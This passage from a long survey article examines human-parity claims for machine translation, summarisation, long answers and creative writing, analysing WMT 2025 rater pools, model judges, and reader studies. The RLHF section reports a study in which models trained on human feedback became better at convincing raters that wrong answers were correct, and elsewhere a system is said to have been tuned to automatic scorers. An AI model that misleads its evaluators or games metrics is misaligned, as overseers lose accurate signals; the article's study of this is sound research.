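The organisers dropped the usual check with damaged translations because it cost too much and was not very reliable. Instead, all the raters for a language pair completed the same "control task", which showed how closely they agreed.

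The test also avoided two flaws of the 2018 comparisons by using only texts originally written in the source language and by showing raters whole documents. The organisers chose difficult texts using a program that predicts, from the source alone, how badly machines will translate it. For the human ratings, they kept the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

### Who rated the translations in 2025

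Kocmi and colleagues describe the raters in general as professional translators, but the rater pools they list are more varied. Translation companies and an Icelandic research institute supplied professional translators, and Microsoft supplied both professional translators and linguists. Charles University used linguists, annotators, researchers and students. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, supplied a "paid expert crowd", the organisers' term for bilingual native speakers who had performed well on its platform.

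The table groups the official results by pool, which the organisers did not do. A rank such as 4–6 means the human translation was statistically tied with the others in those places. The two MQM scores are negative because they count penalty points.

| Language pair | Raters | Human rank | Human score | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | professional translators | 1 | 87.5 | 77.6 |
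| English to Estonian | professional translators | 1 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | professional translators or linguists | 1 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Japanese to Chinese | professional translators (MQM) | 1 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| English to Korean | professional translators (MQM) | 1–3 | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| English to Chinese | professional translators or linguists | 11–13 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Czech | Charles University | 3–4 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
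| Czech to Ukrainian | Charles University | 4–6 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| Czech to German | Charles University | 9–12 | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Toloka crowd | 1 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Maasai | Toloka crowd | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | Toloka crowd | 2–3 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Ukrainian | Toloka crowd | 5–8 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Serbian | Toloka crowd | 6 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
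| English to Russian | Toloka crowd | 9–11 | 70.5 | 83.4 |

When professional translators or linguists did the rating, the human translation was in the winning cluster for five of six language pairs. With other raters, it was in the winning cluster for only one of nine. All eight of Gemini 2.5 Pro's significant wins over the human translation came from the Charles University and Toloka rater pools. With professional raters, Gemini tied with the human translation twice and lost four times.

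If WMT had assigned the 15 pairs to the two kinds of pool at random, a split as uneven as five of six against one of nine would happen about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence. Only two pools, Toloka's and Charles University's, rated the other nine pairs, so anything peculiar to either pool affects several results at once. WMT also didn't assign the pairs at random, and each pair had its own language, competing systems and human translation.

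English to Chinese is the exception among the professionally rated pairs, with ten machines scoring higher than the human translation, most of them significantly. The machines may have been better, or the human translation may have been poor. Agreement among the 39 raters was low, with an average correlation of 0.23 on the control task.

The exception in the other group probably arose because many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, an error that native speakers can notice without training in translation. One system, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, scored only 3.2 out of 100. The Arabic raters also had the highest agreement in the contest, with a correlation of 0.96, probably because this error was so obvious.

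The Maasai result shows that outranking a human translation can mean little. Gemini was rated significantly better than the human translation, with 9.8 points out of 100 against 9.6, but Kocmi and colleagues consider the translations into Maasai largely unusable. The four raters' scores also had a correlation of only 0.17, so they are a poor guide to whether the human translation was as bad as Gemini's.

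The two people who rated English-to-Ukrainian translations took an average of 23 seconds per segment, or 0.3 seconds per English word. That is about as fast as people read a text once for themselves, so it left little time to compare the text with its translation and mark errors. Other pools took three or four times as long. Speed didn't predict how well the raters in a pool agreed with one another, but raters who agree can still miss the same errors.

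### How good the human translations were

Each language pair had its own sponsor, and several translation agencies took part. A weak agency could have lowered the score for human translations in some pairs, regardless of who rated them. Kocmi and colleagues add that the translators were professionals but that their work was not necessarily revised the way a published book or a sworn translation would be.

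The organisers had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, score the human translations for 13 of the pairs. The average was 78.2 out of 100 for the six pairs with professional raters and 77.1 for seven of the other nine. By this measure, the human translations were about equally good in both groups, so their quality would not explain the split.

The measure is doubtful, however. The models gave the Icelandic translation their second-lowest average score, but professional translators rated it almost 10 points above the best machine. Command A, which had not been trained to support Icelandic, scored this translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. The models gave the Ukrainian translation their highest average score, but the crowd ranked it below at least four machines.

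For Russian, the models gave the human translation the lowest average score, and the crowd also scored it almost 13 points below Gemini's. The human translation may well have been poor, but in a separate test of difficult Russian constructions at the same contest, even the best systems made mistakes typical of beginners, such as keeping the English word order.

In the Czech pairs, the human translators had an advantage on spoken texts because they worked from transcripts that people had corrected against the video. The machines got the raw automatic transcript unless they processed the recording themselves. The human translations from Czech still ranked below those of several machines.

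### A second look at the Serbian translations

A machine translation researcher with experience in human translation checked the crowd's ratings of English to Serbian translations and found that raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked entirely correct passages as errors. Four systems had written in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Raters marked every word of some of these translations as an error, but gave those translations scores ranging from 10 to 90.

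The researcher rated nine of the translations again on 40 documents, using the same procedure except for the distinction between minor and major errors. The table compares the researcher's ratings of five of them with the crowd's ratings of the same documents.

| Translation | Crowd's score | Researcher's score | Words the crowd marked as errors | Words the researcher marked as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
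| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 87.4 | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Human | 86.8 | 86.9 | 19.2% | 7.8% |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 86.4 | 85.8 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8 | 82.8 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude 4 | 85.9 | 63.2 | 9.1% | 15.2% |

The crowd rated GPT-4.1 seven points above the human translation, but the researcher rated it four points below. The crowd also marked almost seven times as many words in the human translation as in GPT-4.1's, whereas the researcher marked slightly fewer in the human translation. Claude 4 lost nearly 23 points. Gemini's lead over the human translation fell from 2.5 points to 0.5.

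This is the most direct evidence from the 2025 contest that the choice of rater changed a result, because both sets of ratings cover the same translations. The crowd erred in both directions, overlooking mistakes in the machine translations and finding faults in the human translation that the researcher did not. One person's opinion of 40 documents can't settle how good each system was, but it casts doubt on the official finding that GPT-4.1 was superhuman in this language pair. Gemini remains at the top.

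### Why error marking may miss literary style

The 2025 texts included fiction. In 11 of the 12 language pairs from English that raters scored with ESA, the best system scored higher on fiction than on news, social media or speech. The best systems for Bhojpuri, Serbian, Japanese and Chinese averaged above 98 on fiction.

Kocmi and colleagues found this surprising and offer two explanations. They had too few stories to select only the difficult ones, as they had done with other kinds of text. Raters who mark errors may also give a high score to a translation that has no technical mistakes but loses the author's voice or is dull to read. Both MQM and ESA have raters start by looking for faults. ESA's final score allows them to credit a translation's strengths, but a rater who has just found nothing to highlight has little reason to give less than 100.

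The English literary text was also a single story, two chapters of amateur fiction from the website Archive of Our Own. Scores of 98 on that text are not evidence of how well models translate novels with a more demanding style. Literary translators have judged translations of such novels separately.

Counting only errors gives a plain, correct sentence the same score as an excellent one, so the Serbian researcher also highlighted passages that departed from the English wording, kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.6% in Gemini's, 1.0% in GPT-4.1's and 0.3% in Claude 4's. The GemTrans system had the highest share, 5.7%, although the crowd had ranked it only eighth or ninth and it made many grammatical errors.

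### WMT26 and the disappearing human baseline

WMT (2026) planned to have people rate nearly every system entered in its 2026 contest. Raters would use a version of ESA, described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which they mark and score several translations of the same text together. The conference programme, *WMT26*, lists the organisers' report under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

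Side-by-side rating may help raters who would miss an error in a single translation. If the council cancels a vote in one version and postpones it in the other, the rater has a reason to check the source. Song and colleagues found in 2025 that MQM raters agreed more on which of two translations was better when they marked both at the same time.

When several machine translations contain the same mistake and only the human translation avoids it, a rater who doesn't check the source may trust the majority over the correct version.

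The contest also changed how it produced its human translations. WMT encouraged translators to correct machine output, and planned to have no human translation for many language pairs. According to its notes for a companion contest on automatic scoring, any reference translations are machine translations that either people have corrected or a program has selected and reviewed.

Corrected machine translations are cheap and reasonable references for comparing systems, but they can't stand in for human translations in a test of human parity. Hassan and colleagues complained about such references in 2018, and WMT made them official policy in 2026.

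### The Last Translation Benchmark

The Last Translation Benchmark collects texts that machines mistranslate. Between May and September 2026, Zouhar and colleagues gathered 3,456 examples in 109 languages from volunteers. Most are short, and the average length is 19 words.

A contributor writes or finds a text and translates it. Up to ten machine systems then translate the same text. The contributor looks at the machines' mistakes and writes one or more rules that a correct translation must follow, and a language model checks each translation against the rules. The project accepts an example only if the contributor's own translation passes and all but two of the machines fail. A second contributor who knows both languages must also approve it.

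One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech as "sestry", which refers to women. The human translator used a masculine word for health workers. The checker's rule for this example is that the Czech word must not imply that the nurses are women.

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether the human translations were better by asking 22 people fluent in both languages to rate 317 examples in 19 language pairs. The raters used contrastive ESA to mark errors and give scores, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

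| Translation | Score without the rules | Score with the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 | +9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 | −8.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 61.1 | 51.2 | −9.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 57.7 | 45.3 | −12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 52.9 | 39.5 | −13.4 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 | −11.7 |

The human translation's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4.4 points to 22.7 when the same raters judged the same translations using the rules. In the rating model described earlier, the rules raised d, the share of errors that the raters noticed, without making them better translators. The raters preferred the human translation even without the rules, so the errors they missed shrank its lead but did not reverse it.

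The human score also rose, which the model does not predict, perhaps because the rules explained unusual choices. For example, a rater who had overlooked the word "men's" might have marked down "health workers" as an inaccurate translation of "nurses", then removed the penalty after reading the rule.

This experiment exaggerates the human lead in several ways. The project accepted only examples on which most machines had failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the machines that contributors tried to defeat. The same person wrote the human translation and the rules, so the translation was bound to satisfy them. The rules may also have persuaded raters as well as informed them. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that raters may have already seen some of the problems and considered them less important than the contributor did. They present the benchmark as a stress test, and it does not estimate how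 well models translate ordinary text.

When Zouhar and colleagues included the rules in the translation request, the average share of examples that the models got right rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, the share rose to only 12.9%. In most cases, then, the models could produce an acceptable translation but, like the raters, didn't recognise what made the example difficult.

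### Language models as judges

Crowd workers are no longer the cheapest raters, because a language model can score a translation for a fraction of a cent. But a model asked to score a translation without specific guidance can miss an error for the same reason that another model made it. For example, a scoring model that doesn't connect "men's world record" with the nurses will accept "sestry".

Zouhar and colleagues had six models score translations of 911 text examples from the benchmark. All six gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations a higher average score than the human translators' work.

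| Judge | Human | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machines scored above the human (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.8 | 95.4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.4 | 82.5 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 81.7 | 87.2 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 73.9 | 81.2 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.9 | 72.1 | 23 |

GPT-5.4 Mini scored Google Translate at 62.8 and the human translators at 61.9. The human raters, who judged a smaller sample without the rules, had scored them at 39.4 and 81.4. Replacing crowd workers with general-purpose model judges therefore doesn't stop machine translation from being wrongly rated above human translation, and on these examples it made the problem worse.

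The same six models did much better with the rules. They passed between 90% and 99.9% of the human translations but only 37% to 44% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The human figure is high by design, since a translation had to pass to get into the benchmark. But the models' ranking of systems matched the human raters' ranking far more closely with the rules, with a Kendall's tau of 0.905 compared with 0.349 for the unguided judges. However, this approach requires a person who knows the answer to write the rules for every text.

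Models also tend to favour their own translations. Zouhar and colleagues found this bias in five of the six unguided judges. The bias can't explain the whole result, since five judges other than Gemini 3.1 Pro also preferred its translations to the human ones.

A similar pattern appears in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models. The team's scoring tool averages the scores of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. By that measure, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in reasoning mode ranked first among the models tested, about two points ahead of the next. When a different model was the judge, the same system ranked fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Self-preference probably explains the change, but the two scoring methods also differ in other ways.

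### Do model judges match human raters?

Claims of human parity have now spread from translation to the judging of translations. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) put the question in the title of a paper, *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*

Whether a model outperforms humans depends partly on which humans it is compared with. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators with degrees in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and Tencent's scoring tool scored each translation ten times. English translation experts then revised the annotators' scores to produce a standard. For pairs of translations of the same text, the tool's scores favored the same translation as the standard 59.9% of the time. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and only three of the ten beat the tool. The tool is at least as good as a typical annotator in this group, but neither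 is very good when the translations are close in quality.

The team also stresses that its tool is more stable than the human annotators. The tool's ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points across the ten annotators. Stability helps detect small differences, but stable scores can still be consistently wrong.

In a stricter comparison from Apple, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured whether four models agreed with human MQM raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. The models received the same kind of instructions as the raters. They were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, none of them among the strongest available by late 2026.

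On news and other texts from WMT 2023, the human raters agreed with one another significantly better than with any model, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human level on overall scores for Chinese-to-English translation. The next table shows how much two sets of marks overlapped on particular kinds of error, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

| Marks compared | Human with human | Models with human |
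|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 |

The models came close to the human raters on mistranslations, the errors that had most clearly separated people from machines in 2020. They were much worse than the raters on minor errors and style. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors matter more as systems improve, because they are increasingly the only difference between the best ones. The human figures were also low, so the standard the models fell short of was a modest one.

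Almaghout and colleagues also cite Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), who tested 11 models on 20 language tasks and found that the models' judgments correlated more closely with non-experts' judgments than with experts'. If that holds for translation, a model judge would tend to give the same ratings as non-experts at lower cost.

Developers can worsen the problem by training a system to score well with a particular judge. Before the human ratings in 2025, WMT ranked all the systems by a combination of automatic scores, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair but one. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that it did so because its developers had used two similar scoring programs as a training signal. Human raters placed it first or tied for first among the machines in only two of the 15 ESA and MQM pairs where it had led. In English to Egyptian Arabic, where the automatic scores had put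 it first, human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100.

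## Summaries and long answers

A false statement in a summary is easier to find than a mistranslation because the rater doesn't need a second language. Anyone who reads well can compare the summary with the original, but this takes time. A long answer about blood clots or contract law may have no original to compare it with, so the rater has to know the subject or look it up. In the earlier model, the share of errors noticed (d) should therefore depend mostly on effort for summaries and mostly on knowledge for long answers.

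### Crowd workers as judges of summaries

Gillick and Liu (2010) gave an early warning in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*. They repeated part of the scoring from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, a contest in which systems summarised ten news articles in 100 words. Experts had scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality. Gillick and Liu paid Mechanical Turk workers seven cents per summary to do the same for eight systems. One was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article.

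| Summaries | Experts: overall | Experts: language | Workers: overall | Workers: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' top system | 5.16 | 5.64 | 7.03 | 7.27 |
| Copied opening sentences | 3.64 | 6.70 | 7.06 | 7.78 |
| Experts' bottom system | 3.20 | 5.23 | 5.75 | 6.06 |

Both groups scored the copied sentences highest for language, which makes sense because a journalist had written them. The experts still ranked this baseline sixth of eight overall, significantly below the top three systems, while the workers ranked it first, in a statistical tie with those three. The workers' rankings for overall quality and for language differed only by a swap of two neighbouring systems, so they seem to have judged the summaries mainly on how well they read.

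The workers differed from the experts in more than skill, because they saw two expert-written summaries of each topic but not the articles themselves. The experts were not very consistent either. The contest had received 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the expert who judged a pair gave both copies the same score only 119 times.

Ten years later, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of 16 neural systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The systems are long out of date, but the ratings remain one of the few comparisons of crowd workers and experts on the same summaries.

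The correlation between the crowd workers' scores and the experts' was close to zero. For a faultless summary of an article about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, the experts gave 5.0 for factual consistency and the workers gave 3.8. Another summary, which stated that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", got 2.0 from the experts and 3.4 from the workers. The workers also tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, as if they were scoring one general impression.

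Agreement within each group would not have revealed the problem, because the crowd workers initially agreed with one another more than the experts did. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows for several raters and numerical scales. It was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then looked at one another's scores and reconsidered those on which they had differed most, and their agreement rose to 0.71, though some of that rise may be deference to the majority. The experts were researchers who had written papers about summarisation, and Läubli and colleagues would count them as non-experts, so the comparison is between crowd workers and careful people who knew what to look for.

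Raters agree more when they answer narrower questions. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports an alpha of about 0.76 for raters who checked summaries one fact at a time instead of giving general scores.

Crowd workers can also mark errors that are not there. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 workers mark errors in short hotel descriptions that language models had written from longer ones. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, even though passing earned a bonus. Experts at the travel company trivago then reviewed 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a statement as unsupported when they could not quickly find it in the source. Such lack of effort could lower the ratings of human summaries as easily as those of machine summaries.

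### The claim that summarisation was "almost dead"

By 2023 some researchers thought language models had overtaken people at summarising. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human summaries on five tasks, using 50 texts for each. Two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs, and their agreement had an overall kappa of 0.558. They preferred the language models' summaries to the human ones on all five tasks. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

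The human summaries were not written to compete in such a test. Pu and colleagues collected recent material using methods earlier researchers had used to build large training sets. For news, one of these methods treats the bullet points that a news website prints with an article as its summary. For the cross-lingual task, Google Translate turned the English news summaries into Chinese and a linguistics student corrected the result.

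Pu and colleagues also had annotators count the sentences with hallucinations, which are unsupported or false statements, in the human and GPT-4 summaries. Some hallucinations contradict the source, while others add information it does not contain. The table shows the contradictions separately, with figures calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Task | Human: all | Human: contradictions | GPT-4: all | GPT-4: contradictions |
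|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news article | 13 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Several news articles | 62 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| English news into Chinese | 15 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Computer code | 46 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 151 | 44 | 43 | 26 |

The human summaries had 3.5 times as many hallucinations as GPT-4's, but only 1.7 times as many contradictions. Most of the difference is information added to the source, which may be true. A journalist writing a headline summary can draw on background knowledge, and a programmer describing code may know what the rest of the program does. A rater who has only the source cannot tell whether the added information is true or made up.

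The students may have missed errors in the machine summaries, but this can't be measured because no specialists rated the same texts. The human summaries were weak enough to explain much of the result. In the SummEval data, the experts scored the human summaries lower on all four qualities than a baseline that copied the start of the article.

*Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024) has a similar result that is weaker than it looks. Evaluators chose a model's summary as the best in 83% of votes, but each vote was between one human summary and two machine ones, so random choice would have given the machines 67%. The paper does not claim that the machine summaries were superior.

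### Paying people to write the summaries

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, tested the effect of using better human summaries. They started with two standard collections of news articles and their existing summaries. One of them, XSum, uses the opening of a BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article, so any fact that appears only in the opening looks invented. Mechanical Turk workers judged 37% of the XSum summaries faithful to the article, compared with 97% of those by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

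The team then hired six freelance writers experienced in writing blog posts, product descriptions and similar work. The writers had to pass a trial round and earned $4 for each summary of about 50 words. Mechanical Turk workers scored a sample of 100 of the freelancers' summaries using the same method as before.

| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human summaries | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
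| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The machine's lead in relevance fell from 0.95 points to 0.14, and it fell slightly behind in coherence. Crowd workers did the rating throughout, so a change of raters cannot explain the shift. The samples of articles differed, but the shift is far too large for that to matter much. In this case, most of the machine's apparent superiority was due to the existing summaries.

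Six people hired through the freelance platform Upwork each judged 100 pairs of human and machine summaries of similar length. Overall they liked the two equally, but their agreement was barely above chance (alpha = 0.07) because some consistently favoured the machine's summaries and others the writers'. One of the six, who had also written summaries for the study, chose the machine's 57% of the time, although the machine copied far more from the articles than that writer did.

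Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best model was on par with freelance writers and that the choice between them was a matter of taste. That is plausible for short news articles, but 100 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate preference either way. The writers were competent generalists who had about 15 minutes per article, and a news editor might have set a higher standard.

### Newer models on longer documents

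*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) replied directly to Pu and colleagues. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on 1,820 texts, including Chinese web novels, scientific papers, recorded talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each text, three crowd workers ranked the five machine summaries and the human one, without knowing that any of them was human. The human summary beat each model in 66% to 90% of pairwise comparisons, depending on the model and the type of text.

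The raters scored the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a 5-point scale, but they scored GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher than the human writers for coherence. A rater who judged only the prose could therefore prefer these models' summaries.

Liu and colleagues screened their workers unusually strictly. Five specialists with doctorates, one for each type of text, first scored 20 examples each. Candidates then scored the same examples, and their scores had to correlate with the specialist's at 0.65 or higher on all four qualities. Only 167 of 787 passed. This tests whether workers notice what a specialist notices, which a check with damaged text does not. But it also selects people who share one specialist's taste, and the team later removed raters whose scores differed too much from the others', so the high agreement among those who remained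 (an alpha of 0.70 to 0.84) is partly a result of the selection. The 620 rejected candidates did not rate the main set, so it is unknown whether they would have preferred the machine-written texts.

Liu and colleagues also paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. With these summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly on all five types of text. The writers were not professionals, so time and care may have mattered more than training.

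Document length may help explain why this result differs from the tie that Zhang and colleagues found on news. Among the scientific papers, model judges rated human summaries as more informative by 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 points for the longest. This comparison excludes each model's judgments of its own summaries. Unlike the unguided judges of the translation benchmark, these model judges preferred the human summaries overall, and by slightly more than the crowd workers did.

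Liu and colleagues also re-examined the claim that people hallucinate more. They used four automatic fact-checking methods, all running on GPT-5.4, to compare each statement with both the source and the web. On average, the human summaries scored higher than the machines'. When the methods could use only the source, the human summaries fell below the model average for one type of text, news stories about scientific papers. Writers of these stories are expected to explain terms that the paper does not. This supports the suspicion that some of the human "hallucinations" of 2023 were true statements from outside the source, though it does not show how many.

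### Long answers and specialist knowledge

Research on long answers has relied heavily on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of topics from history to biology. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), Krishna, Roy and Iyyer asked volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, to compare their system's answers with the forum's. The volunteers preferred the human answers by 68% to 14% in one version of the test and 72% to 17% in another.

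Raters hardly needed expertise to see a lead that large, because the machine's answers tended to wander off topic. The volunteers still found the work difficult. They spent about two minutes on each pair and often did not know enough about the subject to tell whether an answer was correct. They could look things up on Wikipedia, but they told the researchers that specialists would be better judges of the facts. Newer models rarely wander off topic so obviously, so raters depend more on subject knowledge, which these volunteers often lacked.

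For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 specialists in seven fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. The specialists compared answers from GPT-3 with highly rated answers from Reddit, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained their choices in writing. The number of verdicts in the table follows from the number of specialists and questions in each field.

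| Field | Specialists | Verdicts | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 20 | 90% |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Physics | 2 | 20 | 65% |
| Computing | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| Biology | 3 | 30 | 53% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| History | 3 | 45 | 24% |

Xu and colleagues report an average preference for GPT-3 of 61.8%, weighting each field equally. If every verdict is weighted equally instead, GPT-3 was preferred in 78 of 145, or 54%, a difference from an even split that could easily be due to chance. The overall figure is therefore of little use, and the differences between fields are more informative.

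In economics and law, specialists clearly preferred the answers of a model that is now several generations old, so a model can beat human writers even when experts do the rating. But the law result comes from one specialist and ten questions, and the human answers came from Reddit users who may have had no training in the field. In history, where the human answers were longest, averaging 356 words, specialists clearly preferred the human answers. As with summaries, the result seems to depend heavily on how much work the human writer put in.

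Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the specialists' explanations for their choices with 50 that crowd workers had written about WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions with the help of web pages. Specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 for crowd workers. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for specialists and 6 times for crowd workers. The crowd workers cared more about brevity and specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups.

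One specialist rejected an answer because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break up existing clots. A lay reader would have had no reason to doubt this. Still, the two sets of explanations concerned different questions and different models, and the specialists wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. The figures suggest that specialists look for different things, but they don't measure how many more errors specialists find.

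Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had three senior scientists examine a model's answers to questions about their own papers. In one case, a scientist and a developer of the system reviewed an answer about how a team had tested microphones. The developer noted that the answer lacked important information. The scientist could name the missing test and also saw that the order of events was wrong. The researchers listed 20 kinds of error from 68 questions and answers, but they also did not count how many errors the scientists and the developers each caught.

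Specialists missed errors too. When ten other scientists assessed answers about their own papers, they readily noticed incorrect or incomplete statements. The list of error types then appeared to help them find subtle fabrications and faulty citations that they had missed.

### When models learn from the ratings

In all these comparisons, raters judge a finished model, but raters also help train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and further training makes the model produce more answers of that kind. If the raters miss an error, the training does not discourage it.

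*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a text or solved a programming problem, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that they were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs as correct rose by 24.1% on the questions and by 18.3% on the programs.

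Nobody had told the models to deceive, and a method that can detect planted deception failed to detect this kind. The models date from 2024, and raters with more time might have caught more of the errors.

The experiment did not include human-written answers, so it did not test a claim of human parity. But it suggests how raters could come to miss a larger share of the errors in a model's text than in a person's, so that the model's ratings rise even though it makes no fewer mistakes.

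## Stories, poems and literary translation

Quality in fiction, poetry and literary translation is partly a matter of taste, so when non-experts prefer a machine's text, the preference can be a genuine finding. Readers who choose a plain poem over a difficult one, for example, may simply like plain poems. They can still make mistakes, such as missing a mistranslation.

Reports about machine writing often merge three claims that need different evidence:

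- Readers cannot tell the machine's text from a person's. Researchers test this by asking people to guess who wrote each text.
- Readers prefer the machine's text. For this, people choose between texts or score them without knowing who wrote them.
- The machine's text is better by the standards of the craft. This takes judges who write, edit or translate for a living.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, readers may see that one of two stories is much better, and so prefer it, but wrongly assume that a person wrote it.

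### Guessing who wrote a text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a language model had written short stories, local news articles and recipes. Each worker read five texts of little more than 100 words. Accuracy was 57.9% when human texts were mixed with GPT-2's, and 49.9%, no better than chance, when they were mixed with texts by the larger GPT-3. For stories alone, accuracy fell from 62% to 48%.

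The workers often relied on form to judge whether a person or a machine had written a text, but form was little help because GPT-3 wrote fluently. In a sample of 150 explanations, nearly half of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only a quarter concerned content. Workers also interpreted the same clue in opposite ways, with some taking a spelling error as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine.

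Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new workers. Accuracy was 52% with written advice, 53% with practice on pairs of texts and 55% with three practice examples. Only the examples improved accuracy significantly overall, and they did not do so within any single kind of text. The workers who practised on examples mentioned content twice as often, so they were looking for better clues but seldom found them. Such brief training shows little about what a skilled reader could learn to notice.

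The human stories came from a Reddit forum, and nobody had selected them for quality. Matching them is much easier than matching a published writer. Weak systems can also pass a test in which people guess whether a human or a program wrote a text. According to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), people trying to identify poems by Deepspeare, a program from 2018, were right only 53% of the time. In the same evaluation, the human poems scored higher for emotion and readability.

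More education does not necessarily help. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each judged six poems, three by a model and three by established poets. They labelled the poets' work as human 54% of the time and the model's 52% of the time. Each figure is based on 150 judgments and has a margin of error of about eight points, so the test could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

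### Crowd workers and English teachers on the same stories

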